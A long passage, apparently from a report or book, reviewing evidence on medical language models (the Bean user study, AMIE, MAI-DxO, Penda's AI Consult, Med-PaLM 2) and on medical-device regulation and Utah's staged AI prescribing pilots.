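Bean, Payne and colleagues measured these losses in a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). The University of Oxford called it the largest user study of LLMs for helping the public with medical decisions (*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026).

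Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache during an evening at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly relied on internet search or their own knowledge.

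The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The figures are percentages of cases:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant lists one in the final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
| Model alone picks the right action | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
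| Participant picks the right action | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

With GPT-4o, the rate of naming a relevant condition fell by 29 percentage points when a participant rather than the researchers described the case, and by at least 31 more when the participant also wrote the final answer. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of listing a relevant condition compared with those who used one, which puts their success rate at a little under half. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right action.

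Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. The models made mistakes too. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants also had trouble telling the models' good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned about 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were on those lists, only slightly better than if they had listed every condition the models mentioned. One participant trusted the answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another withheld a fact to see whether the model would get the condition right without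 it.

Exam scores poorly predicted these results. The team tested the same models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario, while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. Simulated patients, played by a second language model, were also poor predictors. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

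The participants weren't ill, and they earned £2.25 each. A frightened patient might try harder or think less clearly. The control group worked under the same conditions, though, so low effort alone can't explain why the chatbot users did worse. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would surely do better when tested without users. But all three already named a relevant condition in more than 90% of cases when given the full scenario, so more medical knowledge would have helped little with that task. A model that asked users better questions and gave one clear recommendation might have helped more.

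### Doctors with a model's advice

Doctors know which facts matter, so they should leave out less important information when they describe a case to a model, but they can still misjudge its answer. Bean and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*, as evidence that access to an LLM did not improve doctors' clinical reasoning. They also describe an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI's help than without it, and did worse than the AI alone in both cases. In terms of the invented example, those radiologists rejected too many good corrections, accepted too many bad ones, or both.

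Some later results are more encouraging. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised, blinded evaluation in which AI assistance reduced clinically significant errors among cardiologists working on complex cases. Stronger models may explain the difference from the earlier trials, and specialists may also be better at recognising bad advice in their own field. The tasks differ too much between the studies to separate these two explanations.

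### AMIE and the patient actors

If users leave out important facts, one remedy is to have the model interview them. Google's research system for this is AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which is based on Gemini models. Google tests it mainly with an Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), a medical school exam format in which candidates see actors trained to play patients.

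*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on 100 cases that each ran over several visits. Specialists who did not know the source of each plan rated AMIE's management reasoning as no worse than the doctors'. They rated its treatments and tests as more precise and its plans as closer to clinical guidelines.

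AMIE had an advantage on that last point. According to Google, it cross-references hundreds of pages of clinical guidance as it plans, and the team had designed the cases around British guidelines. Following guidelines is usually good practice, but a doctor who departed from one for a sound reason would lose marks. The team also wrote a multiple-choice test on medicines. BMJ Group's *BMJ Best Practice* reports that AMIE and the doctors both did better when they could look up drug information, and that AMIE outscored the doctors on the harder questions.

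In August, Nagda and colleagues reported a version of AMIE that talks to patients by video. It uses three programs. One handles the conversation and processes only the last five seconds of video so that it can reply quickly. A second keeps a list of possible diagnoses and selects the next question, and a third monitors the video and audio for physical signs such as a cough. Fifteen actors played 100 scenarios with this system, with a text-only AMIE and with ten US primary care doctors. Twenty other doctors graded the consultations, partly with a 20-point checklist written for each case.

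| | AMIE by video | Doctors by video |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 91% | 77% |
| Right diagnosis in the top three | 98% | 90% |
| Checklist, all points | 83% | 68% |
| Checklist, history-taking | 86% | 78% |
| Checklist, observation and examination | 74% | 47% |
| Checklist, treatment planning | 79% | 67% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one for the top three diagnoses. AMIE's consultations were no longer than the doctors', at about nine minutes each, so extra time does not explain its better results.

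The largest gap is in observation and examination. AMIE systematically asked the actors to move a joint or press on their abdomen, which earned it points on the checklist, while the doctors relied more on questions. Nagda and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether these examinations are worth the patient's time. They seem to have contributed little to the diagnoses, because the text-only AMIE, which couldn't see the actors, had comparable diagnostic accuracy.

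The doctors could see and hear the patient, but they had to keep their own cameras off because AMIE has no face. This removed a possible source of bias, but also part of how doctors build trust. After each call, AMIE and the doctor answered written questions about the diagnosis and plan. AMIE combined several drafts to write its answers, much as Med-PaLM 2 did in ensemble refinement.

The actors tended to prefer the doctors for rapport, although the difference was not significant. Palepu and Schaekermann (2026) nevertheless wrote on Google's research blog, in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, that the actors rated AMIE favourably on rapport compared with the doctors.

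The scenarios also included only illnesses that an actor can portray. In separate automated tests, AMIE scored 3% on nystagmus, a rapid involuntary movement of the eyes, and 24% on tremor. Hardly anyone can fake nystagmus, so the consultations probably never exposed that weakness. The markers noted that AMIE sometimes failed to advise patients about warning signs. Even so, Google had made fast progress. Earlier in 2026, The Decoder had reported on a Google video system that still trailed experienced doctors in a simulation with 20 scenarios.

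### MAI-DxO and what the doctors could look up

Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) tested diagnosis without using actors as patients. It introduced SDBench, which turns 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The test-taker starts with a few facts and has to ask questions and order tests, each with an estimated cost, before naming a diagnosis. A program called the Gatekeeper answers from the case report and generates plausible results for tests the report doesn't mention. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, uses language models to simulate a panel of doctors who decide together what to ask next.

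Microsoft published new results in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced them in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The 2025 figures below come from The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, and the 2026 figures come from a Korean news report, 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026).

| Results | What the doctors could use | Doctors | MAI-DxO |
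|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI | 19.9% | 85% |
| 2026 | No reference material | 22% | 83% |
| 2026 | Textbooks and internet search | 36% | 83% |

In 2025, Microsoft's system was right more than four times as often as doctors working without references, though few doctors would handle a baffling case without looking anything up. It was right 2.3 times as often as doctors with textbooks and the internet. That lead of 47 percentage points is too large for most minor objections to the method to explain.

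The choice of doctors is a more serious problem. Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that all of them were generalists working alone, while in hospitals such cases usually go to specialists or teams. The result therefore shows what MAI-DxO might offer a clinic without specialists, but not that it outperforms the people who normally solve these cases. Сизов adds that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with the best results from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that Microsoft's panel method added a further gain.

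Microsoft also tested MAI-DxO and doctors on emergency department cases, which are closer to ordinary hospital work. MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the doctors 47%, a narrower gap. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston.

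Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested a reasoning model from OpenAI in another *Science* paper. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the model matched and often outperformed doctors in a series of experiments, some using records of real emergency patients. For one patient with inflammation around the heart, the model correctly suspected lupus, an autoimmune disease. "Real-world" in the title refers to the records. The hospital had already treated these patients, so the model's answers could not affect their care.

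### One hundred patients in Boston

AMIE has also been used with real patients, as Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with an urgent care appointment at a Beth Israel Deaconess clinic described their problem to a text version of AMIE before their visit. AMIE asked questions, suggested possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss at the appointment, and wrote a summary for the clinician.

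A doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it if harm seemed possible, but no doctor did. By the rule of three, zero stops in 100 conversations are compatible with a true stopping rate of up to about 3%. Supervising doctors interjected three times, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care.

Eight weeks later, doctors looked up the final diagnoses of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE's list had included the right diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. The video version, which used a newer model, had put the right diagnosis first in 91% of acted cases. The two first-choice figures aren't directly comparable, but real patients were probably harder to diagnose. An actor's illness has one answer, written in advance, while nearly half of the real diagnoses depended on a test that nobody had done yet when the patient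 talked to AMIE.

Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could examine the patients. They also received AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses before the visit, which may have influenced their own diagnoses and plans. In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they said they had not had a chance to read this material.

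The study had no group of patients who went without AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE changed anyone's care. The patients were also an easier group than the clinic's usual patients. They tended to be younger, and all had English as their primary language and could use a computer. The researchers excluded patients who were pregnant or had mental health complaints. Two people had to leave the study because what they told AMIE differed from the reason recorded for their visit, which doesn't happen with actors who follow a fixed script.

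### AI Consult in Nairobi

The largest of these studies took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits and compared clinicians who had a tool called AI Consult with clinicians who did not. The research team included OpenAI staff, among them Karan Singhal, formerly of the Med-PaLM 2 team.

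AI Consult works in the background of the electronic patient record. Whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the program sends the notes to GPT-4o, which returns one of three colours. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, though the clinician still makes every decision.

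Penda adopted this design after problems with the first version, in which clinicians had to press a button to get advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often disregarded correct suggestions. Penda then moved the warnings earlier, because clinicians found it awkward to reverse a decision they had already explained to the patient. It also raised the threshold for some red alerts, since people stop reading warnings that appear too often.

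Independent doctors read the notes from a sample of visits and marked errors. Korom and colleagues give the relative reduction in errors and the number needed to treat (NNT), here the number of visits with the tool for each visit in which it prevents an error. Together these imply the approximate error rates:

rate without the tool = 1 / (NNT × relative reduction)

| Type of error | Relative reduction | NNT | Implied rate, without → with the tool |
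|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% → 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% → 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% → 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% → 48% |

These are useful gains in real clinics, but even with the tool, the raters found a treatment error in nearly half of the visits. The clinicians were mostly clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, so doctors with longer training might gain less.

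The raters judged written notes, and AI Consult comments on written notes, so some of the improvement may be only in the record. A clinician who asks about allergies but forgets to write it down appears to make an error, and a reminder from the tool would remove that error without changing the visit. This could affect history-taking most, where the reduction was largest. A wrong prescription is less likely to be just a documentation error. The tool's measured benefit was larger when language models rated the visits instead of doctors, with GPT-4.1 finding 22% fewer treatment errors, which is a reason for caution about studies in which one model grades the effect of another.

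Over-reliance does not seem to have been a serious problem. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. The share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool, which suggests they learned to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. The study did not test how they would perform if Penda took the tool away.

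### From fewer errors to better health

Penda's staff also phoned patients after their visits. Among those whose clinician had AI Consult, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

The study was too small to settle the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual threshold, each group needs about

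*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients. For 4.3% and 3.8%, that is about 24,000 per group, more than the study would have had even if every patient had answered the phone. The true requirement is higher, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

Feeling better is also a rough measure of the quality of primary care, since most people recover whatever the clinician does. In one example from Penda, AI Consult led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. The patient probably felt no different, but the change spared them possible side effects and did a little to slow the spread of resistant bacteria. On the other hand, some of the errors the raters marked may not matter to patients.

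The studies differ in how close they come to measuring health:

| Study | Who used the system | Comparison | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Public, with written scenarios | People using their own sources | Conditions named, action chosen |
| AMIE, disease management | Actors | 21 primary care doctors | Quality of plans |
| AMIE, video | Actors | Ten primary care doctors | Diagnosis, points on a checklist |
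| MAI-DxO | Nobody; simulated cases | Generalist doctors | Diagnosis, estimated cost of tests |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 100 patients | No group without AMIE | Safety stops, diagnosis, quality of plans |
| Korom and colleagues | Clinicians in 15 clinics | Clinicians without the tool | Errors in notes, patients' reports of recovery |

There is strong evidence that models now outperform doctors working without AI on some tests of diagnosis and planning. Google, Microsoft and the team in Boston tested different systems on different kinds of case, and all found that the model did as well as the doctors or better. Some of the comparisons were unfair to the doctors, but Microsoft's model still did better when the doctors could search the internet. People who can't easily see a doctor have the most to gain, because they might otherwise get no advice.

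There is much less evidence that using a model makes people healthier. Of the six studies, only Penda's, in Nairobi, measured whether patients recovered, and it found no clear difference. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, the models did far better alone than the people who used them, so a model that does well alone won't necessarily help its users. Penda's results don't justify promising patients a faster recovery, but I think they justify using a similar tool to reduce clinicians' errors in similar clinics, provided someone keeps checking the results.

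Google has since begun a larger trial with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, which Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. The trial compares AI with standard practice for consenting patients across the country, and was still running in August. They mention evidence on safety, usefulness and the experience of patients and clinicians, but no measure of recovery.

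## Hospital trials, regulation and checks after release

Google published no trial of Med-PaLM 2 in patient care. From April 2023 it gave selected customers access to the model, and most public information about how they used it comes from company announcements, news reports and a senator's letter.

### Notes, handoffs and record searches

When Google offered limited access to Med-PaLM 2, Gupta and Waldron suggested that customers might use it to answer complex medical questions, find information in unstructured medical text, draft replies and summarise documents. The Mayo Clinic was one of the testers, according to *Warner Urges Google to Protect Patients* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2023).

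*How 3 healthcare organizations are using generative AI* (Gupta and Corrado, 2023) described three early customers. HCA Healthcare, a large US hospital company, was piloting an app by Augmedix that drafted a medical note from a doctor's conversation with a patient. The doctor reviewed the draft before it went into the patient's record. HCA was also exploring automatic summaries for nurse handoffs, in which one nurse briefs the next on a patient's vital signs, test results and response to treatment. MEDITECH, which makes software for patient records, was considering using Med-PaLM 2 to let clinicians ask questions about a patient's history. The drug company Bayer was looking at using generative AI to draft and translate documents for clinical trials.

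Gupta and Corrado link Med-PaLM 2 to MEDITECH and Bayer, but refer only to "generative AI" at HCA. MedCity News (2023) later reported that HCA's pilot in four emergency departments used the medium-sized model from MedLM, Google's commercial product line.

These jobs differ from the questions Google had tested the model on. An exam question about a woman on methimazole tests knowledge of how the drug can affect white blood cells. Writing a handoff summary doesn't require that knowledge, but the summary has to include the drug and the right dose, and it must not mention a blood test that nobody ordered. A model could score 86.5% on MedQA and still leave a medicine out of one summary in 50.

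Google's announcements about the pilots do not include rates of omissions or invented details, measurements of time saved or results for patients. Its published results are the exam scores, the ratings of written answers, the 20 questions from Stanford, the work on bias and the model's small part in checking X-ray reports for ELIXR. In October 2023, Matias wrote in *How we're using AI to help transform healthcare* that without clinical validation and application, published work "remains just that — research". Google was then still working with healthcare organisations to find out where Med-PaLM 2 was most helpful.

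### Senator Warner's 12 questions

On 8 August 2023, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, sent Google's chief executive a letter with 12 questions about the tests. VHC Health, a hospital in Virginia, belongs to the Mayo Clinic's care network. Warner (2023) correctly noted that Med-PaLM 2's answers contained more inaccurate or irrelevant information than physicians' answers, but he did not mention the eight criteria on which the model did better.

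Warner asked whether hospitals told patients about the model, whether patients could opt out, and whether Google kept the health information in prompts or trained on it. He also asked what test results Google had given hospitals and what it had done to prevent over-reliance on the model. Another question was about sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer a user seems to want. For example, if a doctor types "this is just a cold, isn't it?" about a patient who takes methimazole, the model should disagree. Some of Google's adversarial questions had a biased premise, but its papers report no separate test of sycophancy.

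Warner's complaint that Google had not disclosed the training data was only partly fair. The preprint had listed the sources of the medical fine-tuning examples in May, but Google did not disclose the much larger body of text used to train PaLM 2.

### MedLM and its end

Google Cloud gives 13 December 2023 as the release date of its models MedLM-medium and MedLM-large. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Google unveils MedLM generative AI models for healthcare*, Google said that companies were moving from testing to production or expanding their tests, and that it planned to add models based on Gemini.

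Google's descriptions of MedLM differ. *Our progress on generative AI in health* (Matias, 2024) calls it a family "built on Med-PaLM 2", while Google Research describes Med-PaLM 2 as one of the research models that power it. A hospital therefore couldn't assume that Med-PaLM 2's published scores applied to the model it was renting, particularly if it was the medium-sized one.

In March 2024, Matias also announced MedLM for Chest X-ray, an experimental tool to help classify X-rays, which was available in preview to selected testers. Matias did not link the tool to Med-PaLM 2 or report its accuracy.

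MedLM lasted less than two years. According to a reply in the thread *Using MedLM with google-genai lib* on Google's customer forum, access would end on 29 September 2025, less than nine months after *Nature Medicine* published the Med-PaLM 2 paper.

### When software becomes a medical device

In the US, the EU and the UK, whether software is a medical device depends largely on its purpose. US law covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and regulators infer the maker's intention from claims, instructions and design. The same language model can therefore be a device in one product and not in another. Purpose also affects risk, and Google Research writes that an LLM could do much more harm when used for diagnosis or treatment than when used to provide information about a disease.

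Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. To qualify, a product has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

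Applied to a medical LLM, the US rules usually lead to these results:

| Use | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a note for a doctor to correct | Not a device | Administrative work |
| Suggests treatments to a doctor, with sources | Exempt if it meets all four conditions | The doctor can check the sources |
| Reads a mammogram | Device | It analyses an image |
| Tells a patient which drug to take | Device | The user is not a professional |

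The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its interpretation of these rules in January 2026. Its earlier guidance generally required exempt software to offer a list of options. Under the revised guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a professional a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

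The fourth condition is particularly hard for an LLM to meet, because its explanations may not show what produced the answer and its references may be invented. If the answer links to a real guideline with the relevant passage marked, a doctor can check the answer against it, but a doctor with 30 patients waiting may not open the link.

### Three regulators and few authorised products

The FDA has no separate legal category for generative AI and applies the ordinary device rules. In November 2024 it asked outside advisers how to adapt those rules for generative AI in general, and a year later it asked about mental health products.

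EU law is stricter about decision support. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. The AI Act classes AI devices that need such an assessment as high-risk and adds duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

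In March 2023, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) wrote that an LLM developed or adapted for a medical purpose was likely to be a medical device, while a general-purpose one without medical claims was not. It has since run the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies test new products under its supervision. In its 2025 guidance on software that writes notes from consultations, NHS England distinguishes plain transcription from summaries by generative AI, which it treats as a likely device function. An app like the one at HCA could therefore count as office software in the US and as a medical device in England.

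At least one LLM-based product has passed a European assessment. In 2025, the German company Validated obtained class IIb certification for Prof. Valmed, which answers doctors' questions about diagnosis and treatment using a curated collection of medical documents. The certificate covers only that product and purpose, not other products that use the same language model.

In October 2023, the FDA said it had not authorised any device powered by an LLM. As of November 2025, it had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health. Its list of authorised AI devices has more than 1,000 entries, but most are for medical images, and many use an older kind of AI that gives a fixed type of output. When a company says the FDA has cleared its "AI", the agency has therefore not necessarily assessed a language model.

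### Four problems with checking an LLM

Testers know what input Google's mammography system will receive because it accepts only standard images, but people can type anything into a chatbot. A patient may combine three complaints, write in two languages or ask about a drug that didn't exist when the developer trained the model. No test can cover every possible message, so developers usually restrict the input, the possible outputs or both.

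Answers can also vary between runs. If a model gives a dangerous reply to a question in one of every 50 attempts, a tester who asks once will miss the problem 98% of the time. A tester who asks ten times will still miss it 82% of the time, and needs about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation but may not remove it, because a provider's servers process requests in changing groups, which can cause small rounding differences that change a word.

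The developer may change the model after a hospital has tested it. Warner asked how often Google retrained Med-PaLM 2 and whether it ensured that customers used only the latest version. New versions can include newer medical knowledge, but a hospital that always switches to the latest one is using a model it has not tested. A hospital can avoid this by staying on a fixed version, but only until the provider withdraws it. Any hospital that had validated a tool built on MedLM had to find a replacement by the end of September 2025 and repeat its checks.

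The FDA offers a partial solution for authorised devices. A manufacturer can submit a plan that specifies future changes and the tests each must pass, and then make those changes without a new application. But many companies rent their language model from another developer, and they can't plan the changes unless that developer guarantees a fixed version or gives notice before changing the model.

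The fourth difficulty is that Google never released Med-PaLM 2's weights, so outsiders need Google's cooperation to repeat its tests or try new ones. A hospital can keep an exact copy of a downloadable model such as MedGemma 2, test it again years later and let others do the same, but the hospital also takes on more of the work. Mohta and Golden address MedGemma 2 to developers who build clinical tools, and Google offers it as a starting point that they must validate for their own purpose, patients and equipment.

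### Utah's acne pilot

Tests before release cannot settle all of this, so cautious developers expand use in stages. They first run the system silently, as Google did with its mammography system in London. Clinicians then supervise its use and approve each decision. Later, they check only a sample, and rules set in advance determine when the system must stop or return to closer supervision.

Utah has adopted most of this sequence for Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives the starting price as $4.99 a month. Adults in Utah can get creams and other topical treatments without an office visit. The app doesn't handle severe acne or prescribe oral drugs. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

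| Stage | Patients | Who issues the prescription | Physician's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | The system, after a physician's approval | Every prescription, before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | The system alone | Daily, afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | The system alone | A weekly sample, afterwards |

The pilot runs for a year, until 5 October 2027. Nolla limits the problem of open-ended input by giving the system facial images and structured clinical data, and the system can choose only from preapproved treatments. Acne is also a sensible place to start because a poor choice of cream rarely does lasting harm.

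The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which is responsible for the state's clinical pilot programme, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a tool normally has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it before it can advance to the next stage. A tool that misses the benchmark stays at its current stage, however long it has been there. Companies file monthly reports, and the office audits the key figures and can end a pilot at any time.

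Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier real cases. This is encouraging, but agreement doesn't fully measure safety. The disagreements could be harmless, such as over the strength of a cream, or they could involve a drug that is unsuitable in pregnancy. Clinicians who see the recommendation first may also accept choices they would not have made. Nolla could reduce this effect by having physicians choose a treatment before they see the system's choice.

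The first stage is also small. If physicians agree with 96 of 100 prescriptions, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate is about 90% to 99%. By the rule of three, finding no serious errors in 100 prescriptions would rule out only serious error rates above 3%, and finding none in 600 would rule out only those above 0.5%.

Once physicians check only a sample, they find rare faults slowly. Suppose the app issues 200 prescriptions a week, two of them are faulty, and a physician checks 20 at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the two is

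1 − (180 × 179) / (200 × 199) ≈ 19%

After ten weeks, there is about an 88% chance that physicians have sampled at least one faulty prescription, but by then the app has issued 20 faulty prescriptions. Physicians would find faults sooner if they checked more of the unusual cases, such as patients who take several other drugs, and checked every case for a while after the model changes.

A stopping rule involves a similar compromise. Suppose the state would accept serious errors in 1% of prescriptions but not in 5%. These are the chances that two possible rules would stop the pilot during the first 100 prescriptions:

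| Stop after | True error rate 1% | True error rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 serious errors | 8% | 88% |
| 4 serious errors | 2% | 74% |

For a cream, the state might choose four to avoid stopping a good product by chance. For a blood thinner, one death or serious bleed should be enough to pause the pilot.

Utah has already had to tighten a rule for moving between stages. Doctronic, another company in the programme, renews existing prescriptions. Its system could originally qualify for less supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. Utah's refill pilots cover up to 200 medicines, so that total could average little more than one prescription per medicine, and a few common drugs could account for nearly all 250. The office now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before the system can move to less supervision for that group.

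The state's medical board has raised concerns about how physicians supervise the prescribing pilots. The office writes that where it permits AI to support diagnosis, a clinician reviews the work "before it changes anyone's care", but that pilots can leave close supervision once the evidence supports it. In Nolla's second and third stages, patients can start treatment before a physician has looked at the case.

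### What Utah did and did not approve

Utah approved a pilot of Nolla but did not certify the product, although ASCO AI in Oncology describes it as having "regulatory approval". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants only "regulatory mitigation", a temporary change in how state rules apply, and expressly rules out any endorsement. Nolla must obtain any federal permissions it needs. Its terms of service may not exclude liability for medical harm, and patients keep the right to sue.

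Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that states can waive their own requirements but not federal ones. Gerke asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot began. The decision-support exemption seems a poor fit because the system analyses photographs for a medical purpose and, after the first stage, no professional reviews its choice before the patient receives the prescription. Utah's agreement leaves the question to the company and the FDA.

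### Reporting standards

Other hospitals benefit from a staged release only if they can learn what happened. TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for research papers on language models in medicine, has 19 main items and 50 sub-items. Researchers who follow it report the model they used and its version, the prompts, how people judged the output and how much human oversight they expect in practice. *Nature Medicine* published the checklist on 8 January 2025, the same day as the Med-PaLM 2 paper.

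Other checklists cover later stages of testing. DECIDE-AI is for small early studies in live clinical use, and CONSORT-AI is for randomised trials. Checklists make gaps easier to see, though following one doesn't make a study good. DECIDE-AI would have required a report on HCA's pilot in four emergency departments to describe the errors that occurred, how doctors used the drafts, and any changes to the system during the pilot.
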